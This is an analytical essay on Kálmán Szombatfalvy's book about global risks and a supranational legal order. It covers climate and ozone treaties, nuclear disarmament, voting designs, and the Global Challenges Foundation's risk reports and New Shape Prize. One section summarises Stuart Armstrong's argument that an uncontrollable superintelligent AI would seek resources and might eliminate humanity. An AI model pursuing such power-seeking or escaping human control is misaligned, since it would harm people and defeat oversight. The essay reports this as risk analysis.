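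Governments designed the treaty to deal with two of the faults Szombatfalvy finds in voluntary agreements. They banned trade in the controlled substances with countries that stayed outside, which made free riding expensive, and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. They also agreed that a two-thirds vote could speed up the phase-out of a controlled substance and bind every member, although in practice they have decided by consensus. That voting rule is supranational in Szombatfalvy's sense, but it covers one narrow field and a state can leave the treaty. States were therefore able to make a global decision without a general authority above them, though accepting a binding procedure helped.

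The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up to make other products, because governments assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions of these chemicals are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. WMO has also warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

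It is less clear whether the method can work for the climate. Szombatfalvy notes that protecting the ozone layer was relatively cheap. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. Governments have extended the ozone treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases that replaced the older chemicals. Carbon News reports that 164 parties have ratified this amendment, which should prevent up to 0.5 degrees of warming by the end of the century. That is a large gain for the climate, but it comes from another industry with affordable substitutes.

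### Climate treaties, clubs and local action

The climate agreements have the faults Szombatfalvy describes. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to limit emissions, without penalty. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. Lopez-Claros and colleagues write that environmental policy depends on improvised cooperation, voluntary compliance and "large doses of hope". Like Szombatfalvy, they want international bodies with real power to enforce the law.

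Other scholars accept much of this diagnosis but doubt that the remedy requires a world authority. Walker and colleagues published their article in September 2009, two months before the book's Swedish edition. According to ScienceDaily's *Human-made crises 'outrunning our ability to deal with them,' scientists warn* (2009), they called for cooperative institutions that could enforce compliance where necessary, and gave the Montreal Protocol as an example. One of them, the economist Scott Barrett, had argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty must make it worthwhile for each state to join and comply, because nobody can force it to.

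The economist William Nordhaus applied this idea to the climate in the *American Economic Review* in 2015. He modelled a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no large club held together. With a small tariff, most regions joined at a price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, but the club was harder to sustain at higher prices. The European Union has taken a step in this direction by charging for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement, from 2026. But trade penalties can provoke retaliation, and they fall hard on poor exporting countries, which have done little to cause climate change.

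A club would not need many members at first. Szombatfalvy's appendix lists the eleven most populous countries and the European Union, which together had 68 percent of the world's people. They emitted 21.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2007, about three quarters of the world's emissions from energy. An agreement among these twelve parties could therefore have covered most of those emissions without a world assembly.

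In 2009, the year she won the Nobel Prize in economics, Elinor Ostrom argued against waiting for a single global solution to climate change. Cities, regions and companies can cut emissions for their own reasons, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills, and learn from one another's results. She acknowledged that polluting firms may move elsewhere. Local efforts may not add up to enough, so they are better as a supplement to a strong treaty than as a replacement.

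### Nuclear disarmament

Szombatfalvy expects nuclear disarmament alone to fail, because American superiority in conventional weapons gives distrustful nuclear powers a reason to keep their arsenals. He concludes that only general disarmament, together with a global legal order, can remove the danger.

The reasoning applies beyond the United States. During the Cold War, NATO relied on nuclear weapons partly because it feared the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces in Europe, and Pakistan relies on them against a stronger India. Ukraine's experience also supports him. The country gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for promises to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

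But Szombatfalvy is wrong that talks on disarmament and on the spread of nuclear weapons have had "no results". The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Much of the reduction followed agreements between Washington and Moscow, even though the two remained rivals. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. States can therefore make large cuts without a global legal order, although the remaining warheads are still enough for a catastrophe.

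Arms control has grown much weaker since the book appeared. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and China has more than doubled its nuclear arsenal in that time. Szombatfalvy's pessimism fits the present better than it fitted 2010, when the United States and Russia had just signed New START.

Szombatfalvy's solution faces the same distrust as disarmament. A state that will not disarm because it distrusts a rival is unlikely to hand its weapons to a body that the rival might control. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority and wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first.

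### The proposed legal order

The proposed legal order has three parts:

- A neutral assembly that makes binding decisions on global and international questions.
- International courts that settle conflicts between states and, in some cases, between ethnic groups.
- A neutral enforcement body that replaces all national armed forces.

Szombatfalvy does not want a "united states of the world", because countries differ too much in language, culture, economy and political system. States would remain and lose only the freedom to harm others or humanity without good reason. They would not have to be democracies, since requiring democracy would exclude China and make serious negotiations impossible. He asks instead that leaders work for the long-term welfare of their people, but does not say who would judge whether they do.

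The order would still have much in common with a world state. If the enforcement body had the only army, no country could resist an assembly that exceeded its powers. The limits on those powers would depend on judges and voting rules.

Szombatfalvy asks for a "watertight" system in which no group of states can force through decisions for its own benefit. The population figures in his appendix show how difficult this is. With one vote per country, the 112 smallest of the 195 states would have a majority with only about 5 percent of the world's population. With votes in proportion to population, China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan would have a majority. If every state had a veto, the assembly would be as slow as the negotiations it is meant to replace.

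A double majority would avoid both extremes. In the European Union, most laws need the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the population, and they also bind the states that voted against them. The EU is the best evidence that sovereign states can accept such decisions. But its members are all supposed to be democracies, they keep their own armies, and they can leave.

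### Abuse, despotism and feasibility

Szombatfalvy responds to fears of more bureaucracy and corruption by arguing that every state has both, yet nobody proposes abolishing courts or public health services to get rid of them. This is a fair answer to a complaint about waste, but it does not address the danger of tyranny.

Immanuel Kant warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a single power ruling all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than a totalitarian state, because it would have no freer neighbours to compete with it or show its subjects another way to live. Admitting dictatorships would increase this risk, since their representatives would help control the only army.

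Szombatfalvy argues that if nobody can design a system that rules out abuse, people should compare the risks of the best one available with those of keeping fully sovereign states, and adopt it only if its risks are "obviously smaller". This test is sensible, and more cautious than the rest of the chapter, where he calls a global legal order necessary and its disadvantages almost non-existent.

Suppose a global order would lower the chance of a catastrophe this century from 10 percent to 5 percent, but had a 3 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the order would be worth having, though it would not be if the chance of tyranny were 8 percent. These numbers are invented, but the comparison requires estimates like them, and the book contains none. Szombatfalvy's rule for irreplaceable losses cannot decide between the two risks, because both outcomes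 are irreplaceable losses with non-negligible probabilities.

Szombatfalvy admits that presumably no detailed proposal for a global decision-making system exists, and he considers this the most difficult obstacle. He later offered a prize for designs. But states would have to agree to even a good design, and those that refuse to limit their emissions or weapons by treaty have even more reason to refuse a body that could compel them. Lopez-Claros and colleagues point out that ambitious reforms have little chance of serious consideration, while feasible ones often fail to solve the problem.

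A body with one task would be easier to accept and less dangerous. Szombatfalvy hopes that, in the best case, greater knowledge of the risks will lead fairly soon to a supranational organisation for the climate alone. States could see how it worked before giving it more power, and they would keep their armies and could leave. This gradual approach fits his comparison of risks much better than a complete legal order.

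### Measures in the meantime

Szombatfalvy does not want governments to wait. Creating a legal order would take many years, so he asks leaders to keep negotiating under the present system and to work on the new one at the same time. His main proposals are:

- Scientists should estimate the worst possible damage from climate change and how likely it is, and the public should debate the goal of climate policy, the sacrifices worth making and how to share them.
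- Governments should tax the use of natural resources so that prices include the damage to nature, and rich countries should pay poor ones to protect their environment.
- Donors should coordinate aid through the UN and agree on a common approach to corrupt governments.
- Leaders should try every partial solution that might reduce political violence.

Most of these measures would be worthwhile even without a global legal order. The taxes would work best if all countries applied them equally, as Szombatfalvy says, but a country can start alone and charge for the carbon in its imports.

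Szombatfalvy expected that, without good luck or a new climate authority, politicians could unite behind an effective climate programme only after a major disaster unquestionably caused by climate change, or under pressure from a better-informed public, "perhaps youth in particular". In August 2018, fifteen-year-old Greta Thunberg began a school strike for the climate outside the parliament in Stockholm, and millions of people joined the protests over the following year. The European Union then made its goal of climate neutrality by 2050 legally binding, but global emissions have since reached new records.

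## How the book shaped the Global Challenges Foundation and how it was received

Szombatfalvy left three tasks to others: scientists had to work out how bad the worst outcomes could be and how likely they are, somebody had to design the missing supranational body, and the public had to understand the risks well enough to demand action. In 2012 he gave 500 million kronor, then worth nearly $80 million and roughly half his fortune, to create the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm. The Swedish press reported the gift in March 2013, and he chaired the board until his death in 2022.

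The Global Challenges Foundation says it was founded to raise awareness of the most pressing global risks and stimulate discussion of better and fairer ways to manage them. Szombatfalvy gave much the same reasons in his foreword to Goetz, Akonumbo and colleagues' *Remodelling global cooperation* (2016), an essay collection that the foundation published. He does not mention *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* there, but he repeats a saying attributed to Einstein, that people cannot solve problems with the thinking that created them. The same saying opens the book's chapter on a global legal order.

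These aims closely match the book, but that doesn't prove that any particular project came from it. The evidence of such a link is strongest for the foundation's 2015 report on global risks.

### The report on twelve risks

The acknowledgements in the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) describe Szombatfalvy as the person "whose work is the basis for this report". They don't name the book, but his preface to the report repeats the book's main points: population has quadrupled, decision-makers lack a proper risk analysis, and no global body can make the necessary decisions.

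The two main authors were Dennis Pamlin, who managed the foundation's work on global risks, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that closed in 2024. Armstrong wrote the chapter describing the risks, and Pamlin directed the project and wrote the rest. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, helped develop the method for choosing which risks to include.

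They looked for risks that could have an "infinite impact", meaning the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering without recovery. They began with the academic literature, left out dangers that nobody can do anything about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts, and compared the result with the priorities of leading organisations. In January 2014 they discussed the list at workshops with risk experts in Oxford and people from the financial sector in London. The participants added one risk, global system collapse. The final list has four groups:

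- Current risks: extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, a global pandemic and global system collapse.
- Risks from outside human activity: a major asteroid impact and the eruption of a super-volcano.
- Emerging risks: synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and unknown consequences.
- Policy risk: bad global governance in the future.

The list includes climate change, environmental damage and nuclear war, the worst form of political violence. It omits poverty, which is consistent with Szombatfalvy's ranking by future risk, where poverty comes last. Pamlin and Armstrong treat poverty as a trend that affects other risks, especially climate change and pandemics. They also treat population growth, one of the book's three underlying causes, as a trend because they see no direct large-scale impact from it.

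The last risk on the list, bad global governance, could mean a failure to solve problems such as absolute poverty or a global totalitarian state, a danger that the book neglects. The report was more cautious here than the book, in which Szombatfalvy had written that a global legal order had almost no disadvantages. His preface is more cautious too. In it he asks how to create an effective global decision-making system "with or without a global legal system", whereas in the book he calls a global legal system necessary.

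The preface also defines risk as damage multiplied by probability, a formula the book rejects for irreplaceable losses. Taken literally, the formula would make all twelve risks infinite and therefore equal, however unlikely some of them are. Pamlin and Armstrong avoid this problem by estimating the probabilities separately. They also estimate the chance of reaching an "infinite threshold", a disaster large enough to start a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact.

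For extreme climate change, *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* puts the chance of reaching the threshold at 5 percent over 200 years and the chance of an infinite impact at 0.01 percent. Szombatfalvy had predicted that a professional analysis would not differ much from his own sketch but would be more credible. The 5 percent estimate supports his view that the danger is far from negligible, but only weakly, because the report collects existing estimates and describes its results as placeholders that later work should improve.

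### How artificial intelligence joined the list

Artificial intelligence, which the book never mentions, seems to have entered the programme through the researchers in Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute, made the collaboration possible. In 2014 he had published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines much more intelligent than people.

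Armstrong makes a similar argument in the Global Challenges Foundation report. Neither the makers of an extremely intelligent system nor an international regulator could easily control it. Greater intelligence and more resources would help the system reach almost any goal, so it would probably seek both. If its goals did not include the survival of humanity, it would have a reason to build a world without people. Armstrong therefore considers extinction more likely than a lesser disaster.

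For artificial intelligence, the authors give the same range, 0 to 10 percent over 100 years, for reaching the threshold and for an infinite impact. The range starts at zero, which shows how little evidence they had for a number. For climate change, they estimate that reaching the threshold is 500 times more likely than an infinite impact. Armstrong adds that such an AI system could help people overcome most of the other risks, and he mentions AI-enabled warfare as a separate danger.

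In his preface, Szombatfalvy writes that some of the risks "may sound like pure science fiction", but that it is best to include them because many scientists take them seriously. His own list in the 2016 foreword remained closer to the book: climate change, other environmental damage, weapons of mass destruction and pandemics. The warning about artificial intelligence in Goetz and colleagues' collection comes from the astronomer Martin Rees, who fears that people may not cope with the rapid advance of biotechnology, cybertechnology and AI.

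The book's method applies to the danger from AI better than its account of causes does. Population growth has little to do with that danger, but competition between sovereign states and poor public understanding could both make it worse.

### Later reports

In 2016 the foundation published an annual report with the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The report's best-known claim was that a typical person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. The report compared a 0.1 percent yearly chance of human extinction with a 0.017 percent yearly chance of dying in a road accident, based on about 1.25 million road deaths a year in a world population of 7.3 billion.

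Szombatfalvy had also compared the risk of catastrophe with the risk from traffic, although nothing shows that the authors took the idea from him. Their version is better in one respect because, unlike his, it compares equal periods. But the 0.1 percent figure was an assumption that the *Stern Review* had made to decide how much weight to give future generations, not an estimate based on evidence about extinction.

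The foundation also published views that conflict with the book. In Goetz and colleagues' collection, the philosophers Magnus Jiborn and Folke Tersman describe the United Nations as a system for voluntary coordination between sovereign states. They find that it has had at least partial success in protecting the environment, reducing poverty and preventing conflict, and they suggest that it could adapt to new problems. The political scientist David Held's view is closer to Szombatfalvy's. He argues that international institutions have become gridlocked, but he attributes this only partly to sovereignty and also blames the growing number of powerful countries, harder problems, and the institutions' own inertia and fragmentation.

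### The New Shape Prize

In November 2016, Szombatfalvy's foundation launched the New Shape Prize, a competition for new models of global decision-making, to find the design he thought was missing. It offered $5 million in total, including at least $1 million for the best entry.

The rules resemble the book's requirements so closely that Szombatfalvy's influence is hard to doubt. Entrants' models had to prevent vetoes from causing crippling delays and guard against abuse of power, such as decisions that favoured particular states. They also had to be acceptable to the major powers in the foreseeable future, so a plan that required every country to become a democracy, a requirement Szombatfalvy had also ruled out, was not eligible.

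The Global Challenges Foundation, which calls the prize the world's largest competition in the social sciences, received more than 2,700 entries from 122 countries. It narrowed them to about 60 semi-finalists and then 14 finalists, according to Democracy Without Borders, an organisation that campaigns for an elected world parliament. In May 2018 more than 200 people discussed the 14 proposals at a two-day conference in Stockholm. The Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* lists three awarded entries:

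- *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions*, by Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff, who proposed a thorough revision of the UN Charter.
- *A truly global partnership – helping the UN to do itself out of a job*, by Natalie Samarasinghe, who wanted the UN to hand over some of its work to others.
- *AI-supported global governance through bottom-up deliberation*, by Soushiant Zanganehpour, who wanted to use artificial intelligence to help ordinary people take part in global decisions.

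The winners shared $1.8 million, well short of the amount on offer. The International Environment Forum's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* reports that the proposal by Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff came first. However, Dahl and Groff are members of the International Environment Forum, and the foundation's list does not rank the three winning proposals.

Their proposal is also the closest to the book. They later expanded it into a long work that includes an international peace force and binding jurisdiction for the International Court of Justice. The three scholars share Szombatfalvy's low opinion of voluntary environmental agreements. They won his foundation's prize, so their agreement with him is not entirely independent, though this does not weaken their arguments.

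The prize produced designs for a supranational body, but a lack of designs was probably never the main obstacle to creating one. Szombatfalvy was wrong to presume that no detailed proposal existed. In 1958 the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had published *World Peace Through World Law*, an article-by-article revision of the UN Charter with weighted voting, complete disarmament and a world police force. Governments have adopted neither that plan nor any of the prize's winning models.

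This is a serious objection to spending so much on a design competition. The foundation had partly anticipated it by asking for models that major states could accept, but a jury can only guess what governments will agree to. The foundation has since worked more with organisations that campaign for particular reforms.

Two participating organisations published warm reactions to the conference. Hans Leander, who attended for Democracy Without Borders, praised it for stimulating a movement for global governance and found it empowering to meet so many people. His organisation and the International Environment Forum already wanted stronger global institutions, and two of the forum's members had just won prize money. Their approval is therefore better evidence that the prize brought supporters together than that it found a workable model.

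### Educating the public

Szombatfalvy wanted researchers, teachers, journalists and bloggers to explain the risks, although he gave political leaders the main responsibility. His foundation took on part of this work. It supported a course of study on global challenges for business and economics students at the Stockholm School of Economics. In 2015, before the Paris climate summit, it helped produce the Earth Statement, which set out eight points that leaders needed to agree on. Al Gore and Desmond Tutu were among those who signed it. The foundation also explains the risks through its reports and free editions of the book.

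The foundation also paid for opinion surveys. In 2017 it published a survey of about 8,000 people in eight countries. More than eight in ten saw climate change as a global catastrophic risk, and about seven in ten thought it might be time for a new global organisation with the power to enforce its decisions. Nearly six in ten said they would let their country give up some sovereignty for this.

These answers fit Szombatfalvy's belief that people who see the danger will accept limits on sovereignty. But the respondents were agreeing to a general idea, and did not have to accept a higher fuel tax or a smaller army that a majority of other countries had voted for.

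### What the foundation still takes from its founder

The Global Challenges Foundation's *About* states that its mission is to "facilitate the changes needed in global governance to mitigate global catastrophic ...". The foundation also wants to raise awareness of the risks and of gaps in how institutions manage them. It retains the book's argument that the risks are neglected and the institutions inadequate, but no longer commits itself to a supranational body.

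Its 2026 risk report shows the same change. In the closing chapter, *Conclusion*, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape write on the foundation's behalf that its long-term goal is a legitimate, effective and just system of global governance, achieved through stronger international law and more effective multilateral institutions. They support efforts to reform the UN Charter, which Szombatfalvy also regarded as the obvious route, but they do not propose a world assembly or an enforcement body that replaces national armies. Like him, they want to deal with urgent risks under the present system while working on a better one.

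They mention him by name when they discuss unlikely events with very large consequences. As an example, they point out that countries coordinate a response when the chance of an asteroid impact exceeds 1 percent. They consider a collapse of the Atlantic current system far more likely, yet countries have no comparable arrangement for it. In January 2025 the estimated chance of an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4, which could have devastated a city, passed this threshold and led to an international warning. Further observations soon ruled out a collision with the earth.

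This is a stronger comparison than the one with air travel, because governments already act on the smaller danger. The larger one is harder to address because protecting the Atlantic current requires all large emitters to cut their use of fossil fuels, while warning people about an asteroid, or even deflecting it, would require little from most countries.

Artificial intelligence has a different role in the 2026 report than it had in 2015. Mineur and colleagues draw on a contribution by Denise Garcia, a scholar of international relations, about the rapid spread of AI into military command and control. They warn that the technology is extremely difficult to restrain once armed forces depend on it, and that diplomacy moves too slowly to keep up. This danger comes from rivalry between states, so it is much closer to the book's account of political violence than Armstrong's argument about machines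 with their own goals is. Population growth and poverty, by contrast, do not appear in the chapter.

### The reception of the book

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find in Swedish or English. The warmest praise comes from Anders Wijkman, who writes in his foreword that its ideas on the world's legal order are "right on target". He also agrees that the climate debate neglects risk and repeats the book's comparison with air traffic. But Wijkman was a friend writing to recommend the book, and the publisher printed part of his praise on the cover. He does not examine the book's probabilities, mention that the comparison uses unequal periods, or ask how a supranational body would work.

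The Millennium Alliance for Humanity and the Biosphere, a network concerned with environmental and social threats, lists Szombatfalvy's book in its online library, which Stanford University hosts. The listing consists mainly of two quotations from his foreword and a statement that the views on the site are not necessarily those of the network, so it is not a review either.

Swedish newspapers and magazines took more interest in Szombatfalvy and his money. The business daily *Dagens Industri* wrote about him in November 2009, the month the book appeared. *Svenska Dagbladet* reported his donation in 2013 under a headline that translates as "He gives away half a billion". In 2015 the business magazine *Veckans Affärer* introduced him as a refugee who had become a billionaire and was now going to save the world. *Svenska Dagbladet* covered the prize in December 2016 and described him in the headline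 as a magician who had become a billionaire. He told the newspaper that pursuing a nationalist agenda at the global level was like believing a local party boss could run a whole country.

The foundation's reports also attracted attention abroad. *The Guardian* covered the twelve risks in 2015 and put artificial intelligence and nanotechnology in its headline, although neither is in the book. *The Atlantic* discussed the comparison between extinction and car crashes the following year. This coverage shows that the foundation brought catastrophic risk to a wider public, but we can infer little from it about what readers thought of the book.

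Effective altruists have likewise paid more attention to the foundation than to the book. Some of them worked on the foundation's 2016 report. But an entry on their online forum, Pablo's *Global Challenges Foundation* (2021), is only two sentences long and identifies Szombatfalvy as a businessman and author without naming the book. The one talk it links to, from 2017, had received no comments.
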